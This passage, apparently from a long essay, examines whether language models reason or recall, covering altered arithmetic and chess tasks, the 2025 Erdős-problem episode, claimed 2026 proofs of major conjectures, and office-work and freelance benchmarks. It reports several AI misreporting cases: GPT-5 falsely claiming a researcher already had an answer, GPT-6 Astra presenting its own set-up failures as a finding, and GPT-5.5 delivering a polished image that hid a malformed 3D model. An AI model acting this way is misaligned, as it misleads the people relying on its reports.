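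Extra work might explain more of the drop. If GPT-4 converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the sum back, it had to do three conversions as well as the addition, and an accuracy of about 73% on each conversion would be enough to lower its overall accuracy to 38.6%. That would be a different weakness from having memorised base 10 sums. Worked examples also helped a lot. With 16 of them in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9, and in base 8 a single example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. This improvement seems at least as important as the remaining gap, which Wu and colleagues emphasise, because a few examples could hardly have supplied thousands of stored answers. GPT-4 apparently had a fairly general method that it often failed to use.

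Wu and colleagues' chess test is harder to explain away. They swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% on the normal board to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could always say where the swapped pieces started. According to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), human players should manage the altered board if they have enough time. This is plausible, but Wu and colleagues did not test human players.

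Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested both people and GPT models on letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* becomes *ijkm*. They then changed the order of the alphabet, for instance by swapping *b* and *u*, so that the letter after *t* is *b*. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that people remained accurate but every GPT model they tested got worse.

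### Newer models on altered tasks

Those results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of a set of number problems in different bases. Much of the progress comes from letting models write out long chains of working before they answer, which has a large effect even in ordinary arithmetic. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025). In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), most leading models made errors when adding 20-digit numbers in base 10 if they wrote just the answer. A low score on an altered task can therefore mean that the model couldn't write out its working, and researchers need to allow the same amount of working on the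 familiar version.

Weaker models still struggle in unfamiliar bases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 tries at each problem. The models solved every base 10 addition at least once, with up to ten digits, but on average they failed all 32 tries on 40% of the base 7 multiplications. The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base 7 additions right on its first try, but solved 98% within 32. So one wrong answer is no more decisive than one right answer, though a user who can't check the 32 answers gains little from one of them being correct.

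Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers can make a position unfamiliar without changing any rule. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of these had each occurred at least a thousand times in a database of master games, a third came from random legal moves, and a third had pieces scattered at random. With reasoning at its lowest setting, the models proposed illegal moves this often:

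| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces scattered at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

A bishop moves diagonally in all three. A player who had fully learned the rules shouldn't break them more often just because the board looks strange, so this is good evidence that the models relied on familiar patterns, at least when they answered quickly. The evidence is limited because the count includes moves in unreadable notation, which made up 14.4% of Claude's answers overall, and because Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

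Pleiss and colleagues also gave GPT-5 more reasoning and measured the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, counting an illegal move as 1,000. The loss fell from about 846 to 299 in random positions and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones. It was therefore 16 times as high in random positions before the change and 25 times as high after. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287, and the ratio grew only because the loss in familiar positions became so small. The figures fit better with reasoning that helps in unfamiliar positions but does not yet work well there. A loss of 299 per move is about the value of a knight, which would still lose the game against any decent player.

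Two tests outside chess and arithmetic had similar results. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave small models premises that contradict known facts. The accuracy of the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, often because it recited the real fact. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), models predict how software behaves after a change to its rules. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on the steps affected by the change rose from 54.1% to 78.4%, though this was a preliminary check with 24 scenarios.

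An altered task can understate a model's ability to reason if it is harder than the original, as a scattered chessboard probably is. It can also overstate that ability if the model has seen similar tasks before. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4 did better in those than in base 9. Wu and colleagues published their tasks in 2023, so later models may have trained on them, and a good score in base 9 is now weaker evidence of reasoning than it would have been then.

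### Rewording and renumbering

A milder change keeps the rules and alters only the names, numbers or wording, which controls for memorised answers. A model that has only memorised that the answer to a word problem is 190 will get it wrong when the numbers change. But a memorised method will still work, so success on renumbered problems doesn't show that the model could derive anything new.

The Yale Review describes a version of this test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that has learned to turn every number into an operation might subtract the five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially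 worse when such details were added.

This is a real weakness, but the problem doesn't quite test recall. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a reader could suppose the small kiwis don't count. A person in a hurry might make the same mistake. To tell memorisation from distraction, researchers would need to compare three versions of each problem: the original, one with only the numbers changed, and one with only the irrelevant remark added. Lower accuracy on the renumbered version would suggest memorised answers, provided the new arithmetic was no harder. Lower accuracy on the version with the remark would suggest careless reading or a habit of using every number given.

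### Problems written after training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or very similar ones. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't look for the questions directly, but they can test the model on questions written after its training data ended. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data stopped, and much worse on later ones.

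A drop like this is strong evidence of contamination if the old and new problems are equally hard, which researchers need to check. Finding no drop is less informative than it seems. A new problem may be an old one reworded, because exam writers borrow from earlier exams. Developers may also update a model with data from after its official training cutoff, and a model with web access can look up recently published solutions.

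*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took several of these precautions. The experiment concerned gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. A recent paper had examined how large the steps can be if each one must lower the function by no more than the step before. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/*L* guarantee this, where *L* measures how sharply the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/*L* do not. A second version closed the gap by proving the guarantee for all steps up to 1.75/*L*.

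Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. After 17 and a half minutes, it had proved the claim for steps up to 1.5/*L*. It is very unlikely that the model recalled a stored answer, because the paper was too recent to be in the training data, Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web, and the proof differed from the one in the second version. It is less clear how far the model relied on a stored method rather than a new derivation, since Bubeck describes its proof as a more standard variant of the one in the first version. He estimates that most experts would have needed a few days.

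### Searching the literature for the answer

The most direct check is to search the literature for the answer. Bubeck and colleagues describe how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. GPT-5 gave several faulty arguments, including a false claim that one of the two researchers had already received the answer on a web forum, before it produced an elegant and correct proof of half the solution. They found the other half themselves, then discovered that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full solution nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

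The match makes recall the most likely explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because two people (or a person and a program) can arrive at the same short proof independently, particularly when it rests on a classical theorem. A failed search is even weaker evidence of reasoning, since the answer may exist under another name, in another language or in the middle of a paper about something else. GPT-5 Pro did identify Alon's paper when it received the codes question in a new conversation, so a model can reproduce a result without its source in one conversation and supply the source in another.

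### The Erdős problems in October 2025

The difficulty of searching the literature led to a public embarrassment for OpenAI. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website that marks each problem as open or solved. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the OpenAI mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. He said all of them had been open for decades.

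Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave their account a month later, in a chapter of Bubeck and colleagues' paper. They list ten problems with previously published solutions and ten with partial progress in the literature, one fewer than in Weil's post. They had told GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution even though the site called the problem open. GPT-5 did that search, and Weil made the false claim of originality. Olson (2025) is therefore a little unfair in writing, in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own.

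The search was useful because existing solutions to Erdős problems can be hard to find. Sawhney spent time on one as a graduate student before finding that someone had solved it in the 1970s, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might contain the answer, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

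Some of these finds also required reasoning. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, and proves something more general in different vocabulary. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result about a slightly different question and supplied the missing step. The paper showed how to choose nearly all of a network's points so that they split into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős wanted nearly half the points with no links among them, and the larger group meets that requirement. The step is easy, but a search engine would not have taken it. The October results are mostly close to stored answers, with a few short steps of new derivation.

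The wording helped people take them for something much deeper. To "find" a solution can mean to invent it or to locate it, and "open" sounds like a fact about mathematics, when here it meant that Bloom had not read a solution. People probably also judged GPT-5 as they would judge a person. Someone who presented solutions to ten open Erdős problems, from several branches of mathematics, would almost certainly be a brilliant mathematician, because nobody can read enough to find ten forgotten solutions. The inference failed for GPT-5 because its superhuman breadth let it search that widely.

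Mathematicians have since become more careful, but they still make mistakes. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting failed searches by models on the site as rough evidence that a problem is open. On Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced there that a model had solved problem 333 unaided. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user found a 1977 resolution by Erdős himself. Ten days later Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

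In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so over two thirds of the solutions it produced were already in print. The balance has since shifted towards new solutions, most visibly in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a formal benchmark built on Bloom's catalogue, which still has 652 unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised the solution to any of these unless the solution is in a paper everyone has overlooked.

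## How deeply models reason at the end of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, models solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but models of the same generation could not plan a research project to the standard one research organisation expects of its staff.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

AI's mathematical results in 2025 were modest by comparison. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems that year. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short for the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

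In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and only one had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released hundreds of further solutions to open questions in October. By November 12, physicists whom OpenAI had appointed had affirmed a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

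One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns problems such as giving each of a million linked points one of many colours, where each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it quickly by picking a colour for one point and using the rules to work out its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours' colours and so on. If you reach a contradiction, you try another colour for the first point.

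This method fails when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. According to the conjecture, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell whether some colouring obeys 99% of the rules or none obeys more than 1%. No fast method can solve an NP-hard problem in general unless P = NP, which very few experts believe. OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof was completely new.

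On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room you need to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and no proof existed for four dimensions, so the models could not have recalled one.

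### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the news astonishing. The history of the problem makes such a proof very hard to explain as recall.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. Bernhard Riemann studied them with a function that starts as a simple sum:

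ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The sum has a finite value only for some choices of *s*, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The sum also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/*p*^*s*), for each prime *p*, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann discovered that the function's zeros determine how much the number of primes below *x* differs from a simple estimate. A zero with real part β adds an error that grows roughly like *x*^β.

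The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2. If this is true, the error grows only about as fast as the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by little more than a million at most.

A model that knew all the literature could have recalled a great deal about the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the line, but that doesn't rule out a later exception. Mathematicians had also proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are on the line. In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more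 about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the bound to 67.2%. Even a bound of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros, and exceptions could exist while making up 0% of the total.

AI then proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine covered the result on October 19 in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, that every zero lies on the critical line, followed a month later.

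A stored proof would probably have helped Claude in August, too, but people would hardly overlook a solution to the most famous problem in mathematics. Forgotten papers are more likely to settle obscure questions, as several did in the Erdős episode of October 2025. The proof's length is further evidence that Claude didn't retrieve it, since it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written. Claude must have used many stored methods, as any mathematician would. But people had applied the known methods for 167 years without success, so at least some of the steps, or the way they fit together, had to be new.

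The proof is also deep, in that it has many dependent steps. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed this one with several different checking programs. Lean also makes a proof this long easier to build, because a model can find a faulty step and try again. The proof therefore shows that Claude could arrive at a very long correct argument with a checker's help, but not how often its steps were right the first time.

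Alpöge deserves some of the credit. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more earlier. The result is good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but the proofs of the Unique Games and local smoothing conjectures are better evidence of what models can do with less help.

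Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight they can share. This is a serious objection to treating the problem as finished, but the argument is still long and new even if people find it unreadable. Not all AI proofs are opaque. Quanta Magazine reports that experts have unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

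### Office work and freelance projects

Models do less well at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

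Epoch graded the models' work against the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a 65% score is still a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work from an employee.

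Epoch published results for newer models on November 17 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The mistakes were not mainly gaps in knowledge. In the October study, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher who saw so many blank answers would probably have checked the set-up first. In the November study, models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks and to rely on their first attempts. They also had trouble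 picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better human work. These weaknesses compound in research, because a poor idea leads to an uninformative experiment even if the model writes the code well.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no task met the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If they had kept it, one task might have met the standard, but the models would still have failed the other 11.

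The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and web applications. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to the middle of 2026. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

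| Date | Best agent's model or system | Projects at professional standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise came from better testing. Epoch AI judged that the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The 2.5% figure was therefore probably too low for the models of October 2025, and the models themselves improved by less than the table suggests.

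The index also magnifies improvements because a client can reject a project for a single fault. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*. It meets all ten with probability *p*^10, so a success rate of 2.5% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.69, and 41.3% to about 0.92. In this simplified case, an agent that seems almost useless has to become only about a third more reliable on each requirement to complete more than 16 times as many projects.

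The same arithmetic fits the failures that remained in mid-2026. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Sehwag, who worked on the index, says that agents "can complete parts of the tasks" but mostly can't finish whole ones reliably. She gives the example of a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would buy. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

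The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer, which suggests that the length of the work isn't the main obstacle. The time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how deeply a model must reason to do it. Agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

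### Consistency and judgement

Models also make occasional mistakes on questions that almost anyone can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on November 24, 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the collection starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the same question.

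The drop means that many of the mistakes must fall on questions the model usually gets right. If it had always failed the same 3% of questions, asking again would have made no difference. By comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would answer correctly five times in a row 86% of the time and complete 20 dependent steps without an error only 54% of the time. A person who asks each question once will see few errors, but the same model has many chances to go wrong in a long, unchecked task.

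Models seem to have a separate weakness in judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. In August, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang published a rerun in November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

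With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%. The best model's August lead over guessing is therefore uncertain, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has systematically bad taste. The gap between the models and the human estimate is large enough to take more seriously. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about research, so it can't establish which proposals would have succeeded.

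### Explanations for the uneven depth

One explanation is that models reason most deeply where a machine can check the answer. During training, developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers millions of times. When the model is in use, it can make many attempts and keep one that passes the check. If each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the proof checker Lean can identify. Research plans have no such checker, so someone would still have to choose among 5,000 of them.

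This explains the proofs well. It also fits the results on research proposals, which no program can grade reliably, and Epoch's study, in which models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments. Freelance work remains hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on older models, but it overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 2.3. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at it to notice GPT-5.5's fake picture, for example.

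This explanation is incomplete because models still fail at some tasks that a machine can easily check. One is *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building strategy video game in which a computer can detect who has won. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best model won 20% of its games at the hardest setting, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Humanity's First Exam is another example, since its answers are simple. Machine checking also isn't necessary for fast progress, since agents improved very quickly on the Remote Labor Index without a reliable automatic judge.

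The amount of computation may explain some of the difference between models' performance on proofs and on everyday work. OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the headline of an earlier article that Williams links to. In the mid-2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents normally had a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Epoch allowed one attempt at each task. With a budget thousands of times larger, an agent would presumably make a better animated advertisement.

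But the evaluators had set the budgets high enough that most projects would not reach them. The agents mostly stopped because the critic accepted work that a client would have rejected. More computation helps most when a system can detect that its work isn't good enough yet. The models in Epoch's study often couldn't, and they rated their own output above better human work. Extra reasoning also helped much less on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam than on the written ones.

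Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers on that exam to weak visual perception. It probably also contributes to failures in freelance design, where an agent has to notice that a ring looks clumsy or that an animation is out of sync with the voice. In Epoch's October study, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, though the cause could be poor judgement about what to leave out. Weak perception can't explain the scores on written research proposals, or GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment.

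Another possibility is that models lack context an employee would have, such as which colleague to ask and what went wrong last year. Epoch AI points out that benchmark tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a model could score highly on them without being able to do a whole job. Missing context probably explains part of the gap between a model's benchmark scores and its value to an employer. It explains less of the failures in Epoch's study, where the models had about as much context as a new employee, and little of those on the Remote Labor Index, where the agents worked from the client's brief and files. It doesn't explain failures on easy questions about pictures, which require no such context.

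Models can also have different strengths within technical work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check much of the work in both fields, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps what each developer chose to train its model on.

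### How experts underestimate models

Anyone who studies these failures closely can make the opposite mistake and underestimate models, because experts tend to notice what is still wrong. An editor may write more comments on a promising manuscript than on a hopeless one, so judging the two by the number of comments would rank them wrongly. Similarly, a programmer who has stopped checking a model's routine code will mostly see its mistakes.

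Researchers add to this effect when they look for tests that models can't pass. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that had already defeated some model, and Epoch removed a task that models could do. This is a sensible way to make a test informative, but a new test can then produce about as many failures as the last one, even if the failures are much less serious. Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 9, 2026) that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer.

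Statements about what AI can't do have also gone out of date quickly. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a reasonable correction of the hype at the time, but a poor guide to what models would be able to do by Christmas, because the proof arrived about three months later.

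The same thing happened outside mathematics. The top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17% when the HCAMag article appeared in mid-2026, and ten times as high by November. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win *Slay the Spire* at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. They know a lot about the game, which is nearly a decade old, so the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top human players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest setting, but the result suggests that the model wasn't relying only on what it had read about the older game.

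Hong and colleagues describe a more careful prediction by their colleague Anson Ho. In February 2026, Ho tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed at every task he gave it. He still forecast that it would complete at least some of them by the end of the decade.

Progress has also been uneven, so some weaknesses may not disappear within months. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in November, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82%. On the safety proposals, none of the three newer models in the November rerun matched the best score from August.

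## What success in one field says about ability in others

In people, wide knowledge generally goes with strong reasoning. Those who defer to a model because of its breadth assume the same pattern holds for models, so that a model that knows more than anyone should also reason better than anyone. Some models do reason extremely well, but the pattern in people is very little evidence of how well a model reasons.

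### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between tests as 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better memories and stronger spatial skills.

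Spearman's explanation was a single general ability, which psychologists call *g*. They estimate it using the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum typically captures 40 to 50% of the variation and predicts school results and job performance.

Hardly anyone disputes that scores on different tests are correlated, but researchers disagree about why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes several explanations other than a single mental power. Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests. According to newer theories, abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well picks up more knowledge, which makes the next book easier.

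Whatever the cause, the correlation lets us make predictions about strangers. Let z_A be the number of standard deviations by which someone's score on test A is above the average, and z_B the same for test B. If *r* is the correlation between the tests, the expected score on B is:

E[z_B given z_A] = *r* × z_A

Suppose the correlation (*r*) between a test of general knowledge and a test of reasoning is 0.6, a little above the average for mental tests. Someone who scores 3 standard deviations above the mean in knowledge, as about one person in 740 does, should score 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning, which is better than about 96% of people.

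If scores follow a bell curve, the reasoning scores of people with this much knowledge spread around the predicted 1.8 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. This person therefore has about a 99% chance of reasoning better than average, but only about a 7% chance of having reasoning as exceptional as their knowledge.

### Why the prediction doesn't extend to models

*r* describes how two abilities vary among people, so the formula works only for someone drawn from that population, not for a language model. If it were applied to a model whose general knowledge is 10 standard deviations above the human average, it would predict reasoning 6 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a billion would reach.

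Success in one field can be a very poor guide to a machine's abilities in others. Ilić and Gignac cite several studies in which arithmetic was the best single indicator of general intelligence (*g*) in people. A pocket calculator would outscore anyone alive in arithmetic, but it cannot follow a legal argument.

The correlation between knowledge and reasoning in people can't be used to estimate how well a language model reasons, because it depends partly on people having roughly similar amounts of time to learn. If two classmates have studied for the same number of years and one knows far more, she probably learns faster or understands more of what she reads. A model trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of text could know more than she does and still learn much less from each page, so its knowledge is weaker evidence of its reasoning than hers would be.

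### Correlations across models

Researchers can also treat models as the test-takers and look for a general factor in their scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) proposed this once there were enough capable models to compare. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises an early analysis of 29 models, which found several factors. The comprehension and reasoning factors had a correlation of 0.51, so models good at one tended to be good at the other, with plenty of exceptions.

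Studies with more models found a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac started with nearly 4,000 models from a public repository, discarded near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. Scores on the three general-knowledge tests correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 with scores on mathematical word problems. Wide knowledge therefore goes with better reasoning among models too, at least on school-level problems.

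Test scores correlate more strongly in models than in people partly because of the tests used. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their scores contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac used only the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human test battery, and none measured spatial ability.

Two newer analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind the organisation's index of benchmark scores.

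| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Variation captured by one factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical human studies | People | Varies | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

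These tests agree partly because models improve over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better, because feet and reading skill both grow with age. Similarly, the models of 2025 beat those of 2023 at nearly everything. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the time trend from its scores, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That share is still large, so models of about the same age also differ mainly in overall ability.

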